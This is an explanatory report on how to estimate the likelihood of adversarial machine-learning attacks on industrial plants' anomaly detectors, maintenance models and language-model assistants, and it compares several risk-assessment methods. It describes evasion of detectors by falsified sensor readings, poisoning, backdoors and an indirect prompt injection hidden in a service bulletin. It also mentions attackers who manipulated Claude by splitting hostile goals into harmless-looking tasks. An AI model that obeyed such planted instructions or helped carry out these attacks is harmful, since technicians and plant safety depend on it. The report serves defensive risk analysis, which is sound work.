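# Estimating the likelihood of adversarial machine-learning attacks on industrial systems

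## What is an adversarial machine-learning attack on an industrial system?

Adversarial machine learning refers to attacks that exploit how a machine-learning model learns or responds to its inputs, and to the study of such attacks. Researchers first developed these attacks against spam filters and image classifiers. Factories, power grids and gas plants now also use machine-learning models to detect faults, plan maintenance and adjust processes. An attacker who makes one of these models give wrong outputs may be able to hide an equipment failure or cause an unnecessary shutdown.

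The models sit in or beside operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Engineers often describe a plant's systems using the Purdue Model, which numbers them from 0 to 5. Sensors and valves are at level 0, the controllers that regulate them at level 1, and control-room systems at level 2. Level 3 holds site-wide systems such as the historian, a database of past readings, and levels 4 and 5 are the office networks. Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies.

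### How plants use AI

Industrial uses of AI differ in how much of the decision stays with a person. *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a study by the assurance company DNV for Norway's offshore safety regulator, describes a scale from advice to autonomy. Some systems only advise operators, such as a predictive-maintenance model that analyses sensor data and warns an engineer that a pump is likely to fail. Others act under supervision, such as a drilling system that adjusts its own settings in real time while an operator watches and can step in. The standard example of an autonomous system is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines with nobody steering it. Markussen and colleagues expect such uses to come first where a collision would do little damage.

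Advice looks like the safest of these uses because a person decides whether to act on it, but it still carries risk. If a company services its equipment less often because a model predicts no trouble, a wrong prediction leaves necessary maintenance undone. Few established standards cover advisory systems. Safety systems, by contrast, face such strict requirements that Markussen and colleagues do not expect AI in them soon. For now, an attacker in this industry will mostly find models that advise or control, with separate protection around them.

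That protection consists of barriers. A barrier is a measure, independent of the model, that prevents an unsafe condition or limits its consequences, such as a shutdown system that trips a compressor when its own pressure sensors pass a limit. Markussen and colleagues point out that a manual override running on the same hardware as the AI does not qualify, because it is not independent. A barrier that a person must activate works only if somebody notices the problem in time, and the safety standards that Markussen and colleagues cite recommend crediting it with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk.

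### The attack classes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the usual reference for terminology. It sorts attacks by when they occur in the model's life cycle and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

Evasion means altering the inputs of a deployed model so that it gives a wrong output. In a plant the natural target is an anomaly detector, a model that learns normal operation and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. One common design predicts the next reading and keeps a running total of its errors. In the version that Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, built, the total for high errors is

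C(t) = C(t−1) + max(0, r(t) − μ − σ)

where r(t) is the current gap between the observed and the predicted value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that gap in the training data. A second total tracks errors in the other direction, and an alarm follows when either crosses its threshold. An attacker who can change the readings on their way to the detector tries to keep r(t) within its ordinary range while the machine overheats. The opposite is possible too: push the total over the threshold and the operators may shut down a machine that has nothing wrong with it.

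Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. Industrial detectors are exposed to this because operators often retrain them on recent data as equipment wears and signals drift. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which the attacker uses that retraining to feed in signals like those a corrupted sensor would produce. The retrained detector accepts such signals as normal and raises no alarm during a later attack. A backdoor is a subtler form of poisoning, in which the model works properly until a chosen pattern appears in its inputs, such as an unusual sequence of valve positions.

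Two further classes of attack steal information. In model extraction, the attacker submits many inputs, collects the outputs and builds a copy that behaves much like the original. A contractor with a login to a supplier's prediction service could copy the supplier's maintenance model this way. Extraction usually prepares for another attack, since the attacker can practise evasion on the copy without touching the plant. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model to recover typical examples of its training data. A competitor might use it to learn how a refinery runs at full load. Pressure and flow-rate readings are short-lived, but CISA notes that traces of them may persist much longer in a model trained on them.

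An attacker with deeper access can tamper with the stored model, for example by replacing a detector's weights (the numbers that training produced) with ones that score one kind of bearing fault as normal and everything else correctly. Vassilev and colleagues call this "model poisoning" and include cases where a supplier's component arrives already corrupted. Such tampering resembles ordinary sabotage, but designing weights that hide a single fault requires knowledge of machine learning, which simply deleting the file does not.

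The last class of attack targets language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can work as a command. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants such a sentence where the model will process it. For example, a service bulletin could contain invisible text instructing any assistant to leave the seal inspection out of its summary. A technician who asks for the summary would then, through no fault of their own, get a job list without that step.

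### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, including its design, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker knows it only through its inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the type of model but not its parameters, or may hold data similar to its training data.

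Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because they use interfaces that are open to any normal user. This is true of a commercial image service, but much less so of a detector on a compressor, which has no public interface. To submit a test input, the attacker must already be able to change readings on the plant's network, and each failed attempt may set off an alarm. White-box attacks could be more likely than they seem if a supplier sells the same model to many plants and one copy leaks.

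Zizzo and colleagues argue that in an industrial setting one must consider how well the attacker understands the physical process, as well as the model. An attacker without that understanding can tune only the next falsified value and cannot predict the state of the process a few minutes later. In their own experiment, they found that knowing how the system evolves was crucial for staying hidden.

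### Attacks with AI, attacks near AI and attacks on AI

An attack on an industrial system is adversarial machine learning only if it exploits the model itself, by one of the routes described above. Reports about AI and industrial security often combine these attacks with two other kinds. In one, the attacker uses AI as a tool, to write phishing messages or search for vulnerabilities. In the other, the attacker breaks into a computer that happens to run AI. For example, ransomware that locks a maintenance server stops the failure predictions along with whatever else the server was doing. An assessor who counts all three as attacks on AI will get a rate that describes none of them, and will also choose the wrong defences, since patching a server does not protect against a doctored service bulletin.

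Even careful work can conflate attacks that use AI with attacks on a victim's AI. In *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, a survey of 101 studies, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) list data poisoning and model extraction among the risks to AI models and then write that these risks "are no longer theoretical". Their evidence is an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's model Claude to scout networks, find vulnerabilities and harvest credentials. They manipulated Claude by breaking hostile goals into harmless-looking tasks, but the survey's account of the campaign mentions no model that a victim was running. The campaign is therefore good evidence that attackers use AI as a tool, but it provides no evidence that they poison their victims'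 detectors.

To check whether an attack exploited the model, one can imagine replacing the model with a fixed alarm limit. If the same actions would have had the same effect, the attack did not exploit the model. This test is rough but works in most cases.

The test matters most for false sensor readings. An intruder on a control network might record an hour of normal compressor data and play it back while driving the machine too hard, so that the anomaly detector raises no alarm. This is an ordinary intrusion that happens to mislead a model, even though it meets the literal definition of evasion, since the intruder altered the model's inputs and the output was wrong. The replay would have defeated a fixed limit and deceived an operator watching the screen just as easily, and the intruder need not have known that the plant had a model.

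Zizzo and colleagues used recorded data from a water-treatment testbed to simulate an attacker trying to overflow a tank without triggering the detector. The attacker left the water-level and flow readings unchanged and falsified only the reported states of the valve and pumps. The false values made the detector's predictions match the rising water, so an overflow looked like the expected result of the reported states. Both of the detector's error totals stayed below their thresholds until the falsification ended. A plain high-level alarm on the same tank would have sounded, because the level reading was genuine. The attack worked only on the model, which makes it evasion in the full sense. The experiment assumed that the attacker had perfect knowledge of the detector and the tank, and that no human operator was watching.

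An intermediate case between these two is an intruder who suspects that there is a detector and adjusts the false readings until the alarm clears. This is crude black-box evasion, because the intruder used the model's responses to choose the values. The plant's logs may not be enough to distinguish it from a replay. The classification depends on how the intruder chose the readings, and if an investigation cannot establish that, it is better to leave the incident unclassified than to count it as an attack on AI.

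### Describing the attacker and the attack

Capability is the skill, knowledge, money, tools and time that an attacker can use. Sophistication is the expertise, planning and concealment that a particular attack requires or shows. It is unsafe to infer one from the other. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that examined 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. These attacks were unsophisticated, but it is unknown whether the attackers were capable of more, since they had no reason to try.

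Intent is what an attacker wants to achieve, and against whom. Wanting to wreck a compressor leads to a different class of attack from wanting to know how much gas it moves. Access means the data, networks or equipment that an attacker must reach before an attack can begin. The taxonomy from Vassilev and colleagues covers much of this under "capabilities", including control of the training data or source code and the ability to query the model. It helps to consider intent, access and expertise separately, because different people often have them. For example, a night-shift technician may have access to every sensor on the site but not know how to fool a model, while a foreign intelligence service may have the expertise but no access.

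### An example plant

An invented gas-processing plant with three machine-learning models shows how these terms apply. The first model is an anomaly detector that monitors the sensors on the plant's compressors and alerts the control room when the readings look wrong. The second predicts when compressor parts will need service. Its supplier retrains it every month on the plant's data, which passes through the supplier's cloud. The third is a language-model assistant on the office network, which reads manuals, service bulletins and work orders and answers technicians' questions about them. All three are advisory and cannot move a valve. A separate shutdown system with its own sensors protects the compressors.

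An attacker needs different access for each model. To evade the detector, an attacker has to reach the sensors or the network that carries their readings, which means getting into the plant's OT. Someone who has entered only the supplier's systems can poison the maintenance model, and has twelve chances a year because the model is retrained monthly. This is why CISA tells owners to find out where their training data is stored and how vendors reach it, particularly through cloud or offshore connections. Attacking the assistant requires the least access, because one altered document in its library is enough, and a supplier's routine email could carry it there.

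The shutdown system protects against some of these routes better than others. It will trip a compressor on high pressure regardless of what has happened to the detector, but it cannot detect that an inspection was missed because the assistant's summary left it off the list.

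## What does likelihood mean when an attacker decides whether to act?

Likelihood here means the probability that a defined attack occurs, or causes harm, within a stated period. Engineers have long estimated such probabilities for equipment. If a company runs 1,000 similar pumps for five years and records 200 failures, the failure rate is 200 in 5,000 pump-years, or 0.04 a year. Any one pump then has roughly a 4% chance of failing next year. The estimate is useful because the pumps will wear out next year much as they did before. Pumps also do not react to precautions, so installing a spare limits the damage from a failure without changing how often the first pump fails.

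Attackers react to defenses. Someone who planned to poison a plant's maintenance model may give up after learning that the supplier now checks its training data, or may target the plant's language-model assistant instead. Attacks can also cluster in a way that failures from wear do not. Anyone who works out how to evade one supplier's detector can repeat the method at every plant that bought it, so there may be no attacks for ten years and then ten in a month.

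NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which covers industrial control systems as well as office networks, rates the likelihood of accidents and attacks differently. For accidents and equipment faults, it ties five levels of likelihood to yearly frequencies, from fewer than one occurrence in ten years to more than 100 a year. For attacks, it describes the levels only in words, from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain".

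### Frequency and degree of belief

The frequency interpretation defines probability as the proportion of cases in which something happens over a long series of similar cases. This works for pump failures and for common attacks such as phishing, since a company can count the phishing emails that reach its engineers each month. But it can't be applied to the poisoning of one plant's maintenance model, because nobody has a long series of similar plants, suppliers and attackers to count.

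The alternative, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. An assessor who gives an attack a 3% chance within the year would regard odds of about 32 to 1 against it as a fair bet. Two assessors with different information can reasonably give different numbers, but each must still obey the rules of probability, so neither can rate a successful attack as more likely than an attempted one. An assessor's forecasts can also be checked against events, since about 3% of the events rated at 3% should happen. For rare attacks this test needs hundreds of forecasts, and a single forecast of 3% can hardly be proved wrong.

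In practice, assessors combine frequencies with degrees of belief. They might start with how often intruders get into control networks in the sector, which is a frequency, and then judge how many of those intruders would go on to attack a model. The result is a degree of belief based partly on counting.

### Event, population and period

The claim that "an attack on industrial AI is unlikely" cannot be right or wrong until someone specifies the attack, the number of plants and the period. Suppose an assessor believes that each of a country's 40 gas-processing plants has a 1% chance per year of an attempt to poison its maintenance model, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one attempt in the country this year is then 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. For a single plant over ten years, it is about 10%. All three figures follow from the same belief, so a reader who is told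 only one of them could easily misapply it.

Whether attacks on different plants are independent matters as much as the period does. If all 40 plants use the same supplier, and the only plausible attack goes through that supplier's cloud, the chance of an attack somewhere may be close to 1%, rather than the 33% expected if attacks were independent. But an attack would hit all 40 plants together.

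The event also needs to be defined carefully. An attacker may try to poison the model, the poisoned model may go into service, and a compressor may then break because nobody serviced it. Each of these events is less likely than the one before. An estimate of how likely a poisoning attempt is has little use for an insurer who pays only when the compressor breaks.

### NIST's procedure

NIST divides the estimate into three steps. The assessor judges how likely someone is to initiate the attack, then how likely the attack is to cause harm once initiated, and then combines the two. The judgement applies to a specified period, such as the next six months or year.

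Before the first step, the assessor lists possible attackers and rates each on capability, intent and targeting. Every scale has five levels, from very low to very high. The levels correspond to ranges of 0–4, 5–20, 21–79, 80–95 and 96–100 out of 100, and to single values of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10.

Capability covers expertise, resources and opportunities. An attacker at the bottom has very little of all three, and one at the top can mount and sustain several coordinated attacks. Intent ranges from defacing or disrupting computers, with no concern about detection, to destroying a core function of the organisation. In the upper-middle levels, the attacker also wants to stay hidden and keep a foothold for later. Targeting measures how closely the attacker has focused on this victim. At the low level, the attacker uses public information to pick a class of organisations and takes whatever opportunity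 comes up within it. At the very high level, the attacker has studied the organisation and its suppliers and partners. An attacker who approaches the example plant's maintenance model through the supplier's cloud would fit this level.

The assessor uses these ratings to judge how likely an attacker is to start an attack, but NIST prescribes no formula. A formula would be hard to justify, because the intent scale measures how ambitious an attacker is, not how likely it is to act. A ransomware gang that extorts every company it can break into, and does not mind being noticed, rates low on intent. An intelligence service that wants the ability to disable a gas plant rates high, although it may wait for years or never act. The gang is still much more likely to attack the plant this year.

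For the second step, the assessor considers the severity of the plant's vulnerabilities and its predisposing conditions, NIST's term for circumstances that make harm more or less likely once an attack begins. For example, a detector on a computer with no outside connection is less exposed to network attacks. NIST also suggests considering the attacker's capability again in this step, so a capable attacker raises both the likelihood of initiation and the likelihood of harm.

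The last step combines the two ratings using a look-up table. Suppose the assessor thinks that an intelligence service is unlikely to poison the maintenance model this year ("low"), but that poisoning, if it began, would be highly likely to leave essential servicing undone ("high"). NIST's table gives an overall likelihood of "moderate". If the ranges were probabilities, this would be an error, because even the tops of the two ranges, 20% and 95%, multiply to 19%, which is still "low". The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* proposes a corrected table, made by multiplying the ends of the two ranges and taking the midpoint. There, "high" combined with "high" becomes "moderate", because the product ranges from 64% to 90%, with a midpoint of 77%.

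The correction assumes that the numbers are probabilities, which NIST denies in a footnote. NIST describes likelihood as a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, and its procedure produces a rank on a five-step scale. The FAIR Institute also promotes a rival method. Still, its arithmetic exposes a real danger that anyone who sees "80–95" beside the word "high" will read it as a percentage.

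### The IEC 62443 security levels

IEC 62443, the main family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, grades protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand. The table follows the definitions in ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* (2020), a guide from an industry alliance of the International Society of Automation.

| Security level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
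|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

The plant's owner divides the system into zones, groups of equipment with common security needs, and sets a target level for each. Suppliers state the level their products can reach when properly configured, and a later check establishes the level the installed system has achieved. A target of level 3 for the compressor network means that the network should withstand a moderately funded attacker who understands control systems. The target does not specify how likely such an attacker is to appear.

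The skill column also fits attacks on models poorly. A machine-learning expert who has never seen an industrial controller might be able to plant a backdoor in the supplier's training data, but that expert's skills are neither "generic" nor specific to industrial control.

The standard's part on risk assessment lets the owner choose the method, as ISAGCA notes. According to *Applied Risk Management for Plant Operators & Asset Owners* (2025), a guide from VDMA, the German machinery industry's association, that part offers little help with likelihood beyond a simple annex based on how often events occur. An attack on a plant's machine-learning model may have no record of past occurrences, so VDMA replaces frequency with attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs.

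### Methods made for machine learning

General procedures require the assessor to work out which attacks on a model are feasible. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates this for owners who know their own system but not adversarial machine learning. The owner chooses one type of attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and fills in a questionnaire about the model, the attacker's opportunities and the harm different failures would cause. The software then scores a fixed list of attacks.

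Each attack depends on several feasibility factors, such as the ability to alter training data or to see the model's outputs. The questionnaire gives each factor a value between 0 and 1, and the software multiplies the values of the factors each attack needs. It does this separately for digital attacks, such as sending false data through an interface, and for physical ones, such as interfering with a sensor. It then takes logarithms and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack on the list scores 1 and the least feasible scores 0.

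The next input is a success rate, which comes from a database of attacks published in major journals and conferences since 2010. If no published attack matches the owner's system, the software uses less similar ones and gives them less weight. A language model extracted the records from the papers. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. For each mode of attack,

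L = rescaled feasibility × published success rate

and the two modes combine as 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical). The software multiplies this "likelihood" by an impact score and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10. The owner receives a ranked list of attacks.

The rescaling prevents L from being a probability. Suppose three attacks have raw feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. After logarithms and rescaling, they score 1, 0.5 and 0. If the owner then makes every attack a hundred times less feasible, the scores do not change. The owner can use the scores to help decide which attack to deal with first, but not to judge whether the plant has become safer or is safer than another plant.

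FRAME's likelihood also has no term for whether the attacker chooses to act, so it is closer to the chance that an attack would work if somebody tried it. Shapira and colleagues tested the method on six real applications, including an email security system, and found that its results agreed well with experts' views. This agreement supports the ranking but is not evidence of how often attacks happen.

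Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021), in *A Modified Drake Equation for Assessing Adversarial Risk to Machine Learning Models*, attempt a count of successful attacks. The astronomer Frank Drake estimated the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying a rate of star formation by a chain of fractions and a length of time. The version for machine learning is

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

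R stands for the size of the organisation behind the model, and f_p for how openly it has published the model (0, 0.5 or 1). The next three factors are scores for the model's number of parameters, its performance relative to the best available model, and the quality of its training data. The factor f_c reflects how freely outsiders can query the model, and L is the number of years the model has been public.

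Kalin and colleagues use the number of authors on a model's paper for R in their worked example, because staff numbers are hard to find. The language model T5 gets 9 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 14.4, and GPT-3 gets 5.81. Although they call N a number of successful attacks, its unit here is authors multiplied by years. Counting employees instead of authors would change N enormously, even though the danger would be the same. At best, N therefore ranks models, and it can't be used as a probability or a count. Kalin and colleagues present the equation as a heuristic and themselves ask what the right units would be.

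The equation transfers badly to industry. A detector that a plant trained for its own use and never published would most naturally score 0 on f_p, so N would be 0 even if a disgruntled engineer had full access to the detector. The factors also overlap. Openness and ease of querying have a correlation of 1.000 among the models in the example, so the equation in effect counts the same property twice.

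### Why multiplying ranks fails

An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring how far apart they are. "High" is above "moderate", but that doesn't make it twice as much. Multiplying such ranks gives results that depend on the arbitrary numbers assigned to them.

If an assessor multiplies NIST's single values instead of using the look-up table, the ranking of two attacks can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one attack is "low" on initiation and "very high" on harm, and another is "moderate" on both. With NIST's values of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10, the first scores 2 × 10 = 20 and the second 5 × 5 = 25, so the second ranks as worse. Numbering the same five levels from 1 to 5 is equally correct, but the scores are then 2 × 5 = 10 and 3 × 3 = 9, so the first ranks as worse.

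Using a look-up table instead of multiplication still loses information. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that tables combining frequency and severity can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent events tend to be mild and rare events severe, as is common in industry, decisions based on such a table can be worse than random ones.

The argument that a rough ranking is better than none, and that most assessors have no better numbers, is reasonable when the differences between attacks are large. A team that rates one attack "very high" on everything and another "very low" on everything does not need a probability to know where to begin. The argument is weaker for attacks in the middle, where most fall and where NIST's "moderate" range runs from 21 to 79.

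### When the factors depend on each other

Many security agencies estimate the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the loss if it does (consequence), and multiply the three. Cox raised a separate objection to this method in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008), which applies even when all three are proper numbers. Attackers prefer targets that are weak and valuable, so the threat depends on the other two factors, and a team that estimates each on its own will miss the connection.

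An invented case shows how large the error can be. An assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a copy of the plant's detector has leaked. With a leaked copy, an attack this year has a probability of 50% and would succeed 80% of the time. Without one, the figures are 2% and 10%. The probability of a successful attack is then

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.042

or about 4%. Separate teams would average the threat to 6.8% and the vulnerability to 17%, and multiply these to get about 1.2%. Their estimate is less than a third of the right figure, because an attack is most probable in exactly the circumstances where it would succeed.

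Estimates also go out of date because attackers adapt. NIST calls this threat shifting and describes four forms: attackers can delay, choose another target, add resources or change their method. If the owner of the example plant protects the compressor detector because it ranked first, an attacker may switch to the maintenance model, making the ranking wrong as soon as the owner acts on it.

Intent cannot be a fixed property of an attacker either, because people rarely attempt what they expect to fail at. In the simplest model, an attacker acts if

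q × B > C

where q is the attacker's own estimate of the chance of success, B is the gain from success and C is the cost of trying, including the risk of arrest. If the gain is five times the cost, the attacker acts whenever q is above 20%. A defence that lowers q from 30% to 15% does not halve the chance of an attack by this person but removes it. A secret defence does not lower q at all. It makes the attack less likely to succeed, but the attacker still tries.

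### Modelling the attacker's choice

David Ríos Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks answered this difficulty in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). They accept that the probability of an attack depends on the defence, and calculate it from a model of the attacker's decision. For a defence d that the attacker can observe, the attacker chooses the action a with the highest expected value

V(a, d) = Σ u(a, s) × p(s | a, d)

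where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s, u is the value that the attacker places on an outcome, and p is the probability that the attacker gives it. Doing nothing, or attacking somebody else, is among the actions.

The defender does not know u or p. Classical game theory usually assumes that the players share knowledge of each other's payoffs, or at least of the probabilities of those payoffs. Ríos Insua, Rios and Banks instead let the defender express uncertainty about the attacker as probability distributions. A computer draws values of u and p from these distributions many times and finds the attacker's best action for each draw. The proportion of draws in which attacking is the best action is the defender's probability of that attack, given the defence d. The defender repeats this for each possible defence and chooses the one with the best expected result.

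In the simple model above, suppose the cost of trying is 1 and the gain is 2, 5 or 10 with equal probability. Suppose also that the attacker's estimate of the chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40%. An attacker with a gain of 2 never acts, one with a gain of 5 acts in half the draws, and one with a gain of 10 acts in three quarters. Averaging these gives a probability of attack of about 42%. A visible defence that halves the attacker's estimate of success lowers that probability by 60%, to about 17%. The numbers are invented and apply only to an attacker who is already considering this plant, but they illustrate how a defence can reduce the probability of an attack by a larger proportion than it reduces the attacker's estimate of success.

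This output is a true probability, meaning a degree of belief, and it changes when the defence changes. The method's weakness is its inputs, since someone still has to judge what an unknown attacker wants and believes. It also assumes that attackers weigh gains and losses consistently, which may be truer of a criminal business than of an angry former employee. If the attacker cannot see the defence, the defender must model what the attacker thinks the defender will do. This leads to a regress, which analysts usually stop after a step or two. Even so, explicit guesses about an attacker's gains and losses are easier to challenge than an intent score of 8.

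### Deciding without a likelihood

Some safety specialists would not estimate the likelihood of an attack that could cause severe harm. Nuclear regulation works largely this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a design-basis threat, a description of the attackers that a power station must be able to defeat. It includes well-trained armed groups, help from insiders, vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. The operator has to show that its defences would work against these threats, and cannot argue instead that such an attack is improbable.

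Idaho National Laboratory developed a related approach for industry called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, which Andrew Bochman and Sarah Freeman describe in *Countering Cyber Sabotage* (2021). Engineers start with the events that an organisation could not survive and assume that a skilled and determined attacker will get in. They trace how the attacker could cause each event, then change the process so that a digital attack can no longer cause it, for example by fitting a mechanical trip that no software can override. In the example plant, this approach would favour spending money on the independent shutdown system over debating who might attack the detector.

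The case for this approach is strong where a single event could kill people. Evidence about attackers is thin, attackers adapt to whatever the owner does in response to the estimate, and the owner can use a low estimate to justify leaving a dangerous weakness in place. An independent barrier also protects against ordinary faults in the model, so the money spent on it is not wasted if no one attacks.

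But a plant has hundreds of weaknesses, and most of them would not kill anybody. VDMA wrote its guide for manufacturers with limited security budgets who need to know which measures to buy first. An owner who ignores likelihood would have to give the same priority to a theft of maintenance data that might happen every year and one that might happen once in a thousand years. The VDMA guide leaves out safety instrumented systems, which shut a process down in an emergency, and refers owners who have them to separate standards. That division seems right for attacks on models too. Barriers should cover the worst outcomes regardless of how likely an attack seems, and likelihood estimates can guide spending on the rest.

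Defining a design-basis threat still requires some judgement of likelihood, because somebody has to decide which attackers to include. US rules, for example, do not require nuclear operators to defend against an attack by an enemy state. Setting a security level under IEC 62443 involves the same kind of choice. An owner who chooses level 3 over level 4 has decided that the best-resourced attackers are either someone else's responsibility or too unlikely to justify the expense.

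### Words for probabilities

Assessors often report a likelihood in words, which readers interpret differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, gave the classic example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", by which Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

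Intelligence bodies now publish numerical ranges for the probability terms they use. The US ranges below come from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), and the approximate British ranges come from the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
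| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British ranges have gaps between them, which discourages arguments over whether 21% is "unlikely" or "highly unlikely". A more serious problem for a plant is that NIST puts "unlikely" at 5–20 on its own scale, while the US intelligence range for the same word begins at 20%. An assessor who copies "unlikely" from an intelligence briefing into a NIST table unknowingly lowers the estimate. Naming the scale and writing the range beside the word avoids this.

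The US directive also requires analysts to state a likelihood and their confidence in it in separate sentences. Confidence refers to the quality of the evidence, not to the event itself. An assessor may judge an attack very unlikely with low confidence if nobody has looked for such attacks, or with high confidence if the plant's model has no connection to anything an outsider could reach.

These scales suit political events better than rare industrial ones. They have a single term for all probabilities below 5%, whereas safety engineers routinely distinguish an accident expected once in a hundred years from one expected once in ten thousand. For an attack on a plant's model, a range such as "between 0.1% and 2% for this plant in the next year" is more informative than "remote", if the assessor can explain how they arrived at both ends.

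## How much skill does an attack on an industrial model require?

The skill an attack requires affects its likelihood by limiting how many people could attempt it and by affecting how often an attempt would succeed. Attacks on industrial models require skills from several professions. Calling an attack "sophisticated" doesn't show which skills it requires, so it helps to consider each one separately.

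### The parts of the requirement

The attacker first has to reach the data or the network. For the example plant's anomaly detector, this takes ordinary intrusion skills and some knowledge of industrial protocols, but no machine learning. For the maintenance model, a stolen password to the supplier's cloud may be enough.

The attacker also has to understand the process. When a compressor works harder, its discharge pressure, temperature and motor current tend to rise together. False readings that don't fit such relationships will look odd to an engineer, and to a detector that has learned them. The plant's process engineers already know these relationships, but an outsider would have to piece them together from drawings, manuals and weeks of recorded data.

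Learning about the model requires machine-learning expertise. The attacker needs to find out which readings the detector uses, how far back those readings go and how large an error triggers an alarm. Without a copy of the detector, the attacker can train a substitute on recorded plant data and hope that inputs that evade the substitute also evade the original.

Producing false values takes expertise in both machine learning and the industrial process. The values must be physically possible, agree with the readings the attacker does not control, and still serve the attacker's purpose. Zizzo and colleagues add that the network traffic limits what an attacker can alter, because changing some fields makes the message invalid and others are encrypted.

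The attacker also has to deliver the change in time. If the detector takes a reading every second, the attacker needs a suitable false value every second for as long as the attack lasts, which requires control engineering and reliable software. Zizzo and colleagues count being able to choose when to start as part of an attacker's strength, since a system is more vulnerable at some times than at others. They also point out that an operator may notice a change large enough to fool the detector. This matters less in a power grid, where the process can change faster than a person can react.

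Finally, an attacker who wants to wreck a compressor must get past barriers such as the shutdown system, a separate task that requires knowledge of safety controllers. An attacker who only wants the compressors to wear out sooner may be able to skip this step, because slow wear doesn't necessarily cross a trip limit.

Attacking the plant's language-model assistant takes much less skill. To plant an instruction in a service bulletin, an attacker mainly needs to know how such documents circulate and what technicians ask the assistant about.

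### Laboratory attacks before 2025

Published experiments mostly test the machine-learning parts of an attack and assume the attacker can do the rest. Those from 2019 and 2020 are dated, but they identified problems that any attacker on a plant still faces. These and later experiments measure results by recall, precision and F1 score. Recall (R) is the share of attacks that a detector catches, and precision (P) is the share of its alarms that are real attacks. The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

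In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Anthi, Williams and colleagues attacked two detectors based on decision trees and trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless events. The data came from a scaled-down power system and contained about 78,000 records with 128 features each. The grey-box attacker had the training data and knew the features but not the model. The detectors had F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.87 on unaltered data, and adversarial samples lowered their performance by 16 and 20 percentage points.

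This attack operated on a table of 128 recorded features, of which 116 were electrical measurements from four devices and 12 came from logs, including alerts from a separate intrusion detector. An attacker on a real grid might falsify the measurements of a device they controlled, but would have no direct way to set another system's alerts. The drop in performance therefore does not show how many devices an attacker would need to control.

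Much of the other research uses SWaT, a water-treatment testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The data for the tank experiment described earlier also came from SWaT. According to Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, the testbed has six stages and 51 sensors and actuators. The dataset covers eleven days, and researchers carried out 36 attacks on the plant during the last four.

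*Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019), from the group behind the tank experiment, used SWaT to measure how many sensors an attacker must control. The detector again worked by predicting the next readings. During a real attack on the water process, the attacker could falsify part of the data on its way to the detector. With only continuous readings, such as levels and flows, the attacker had to control an average of 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors to hide the attack. When the data also included discrete values, such as whether a pump is on, the average was 3.74 out of 26. These numbers are small, but the attacker must know which three or four sensors to falsify and be able to control them.

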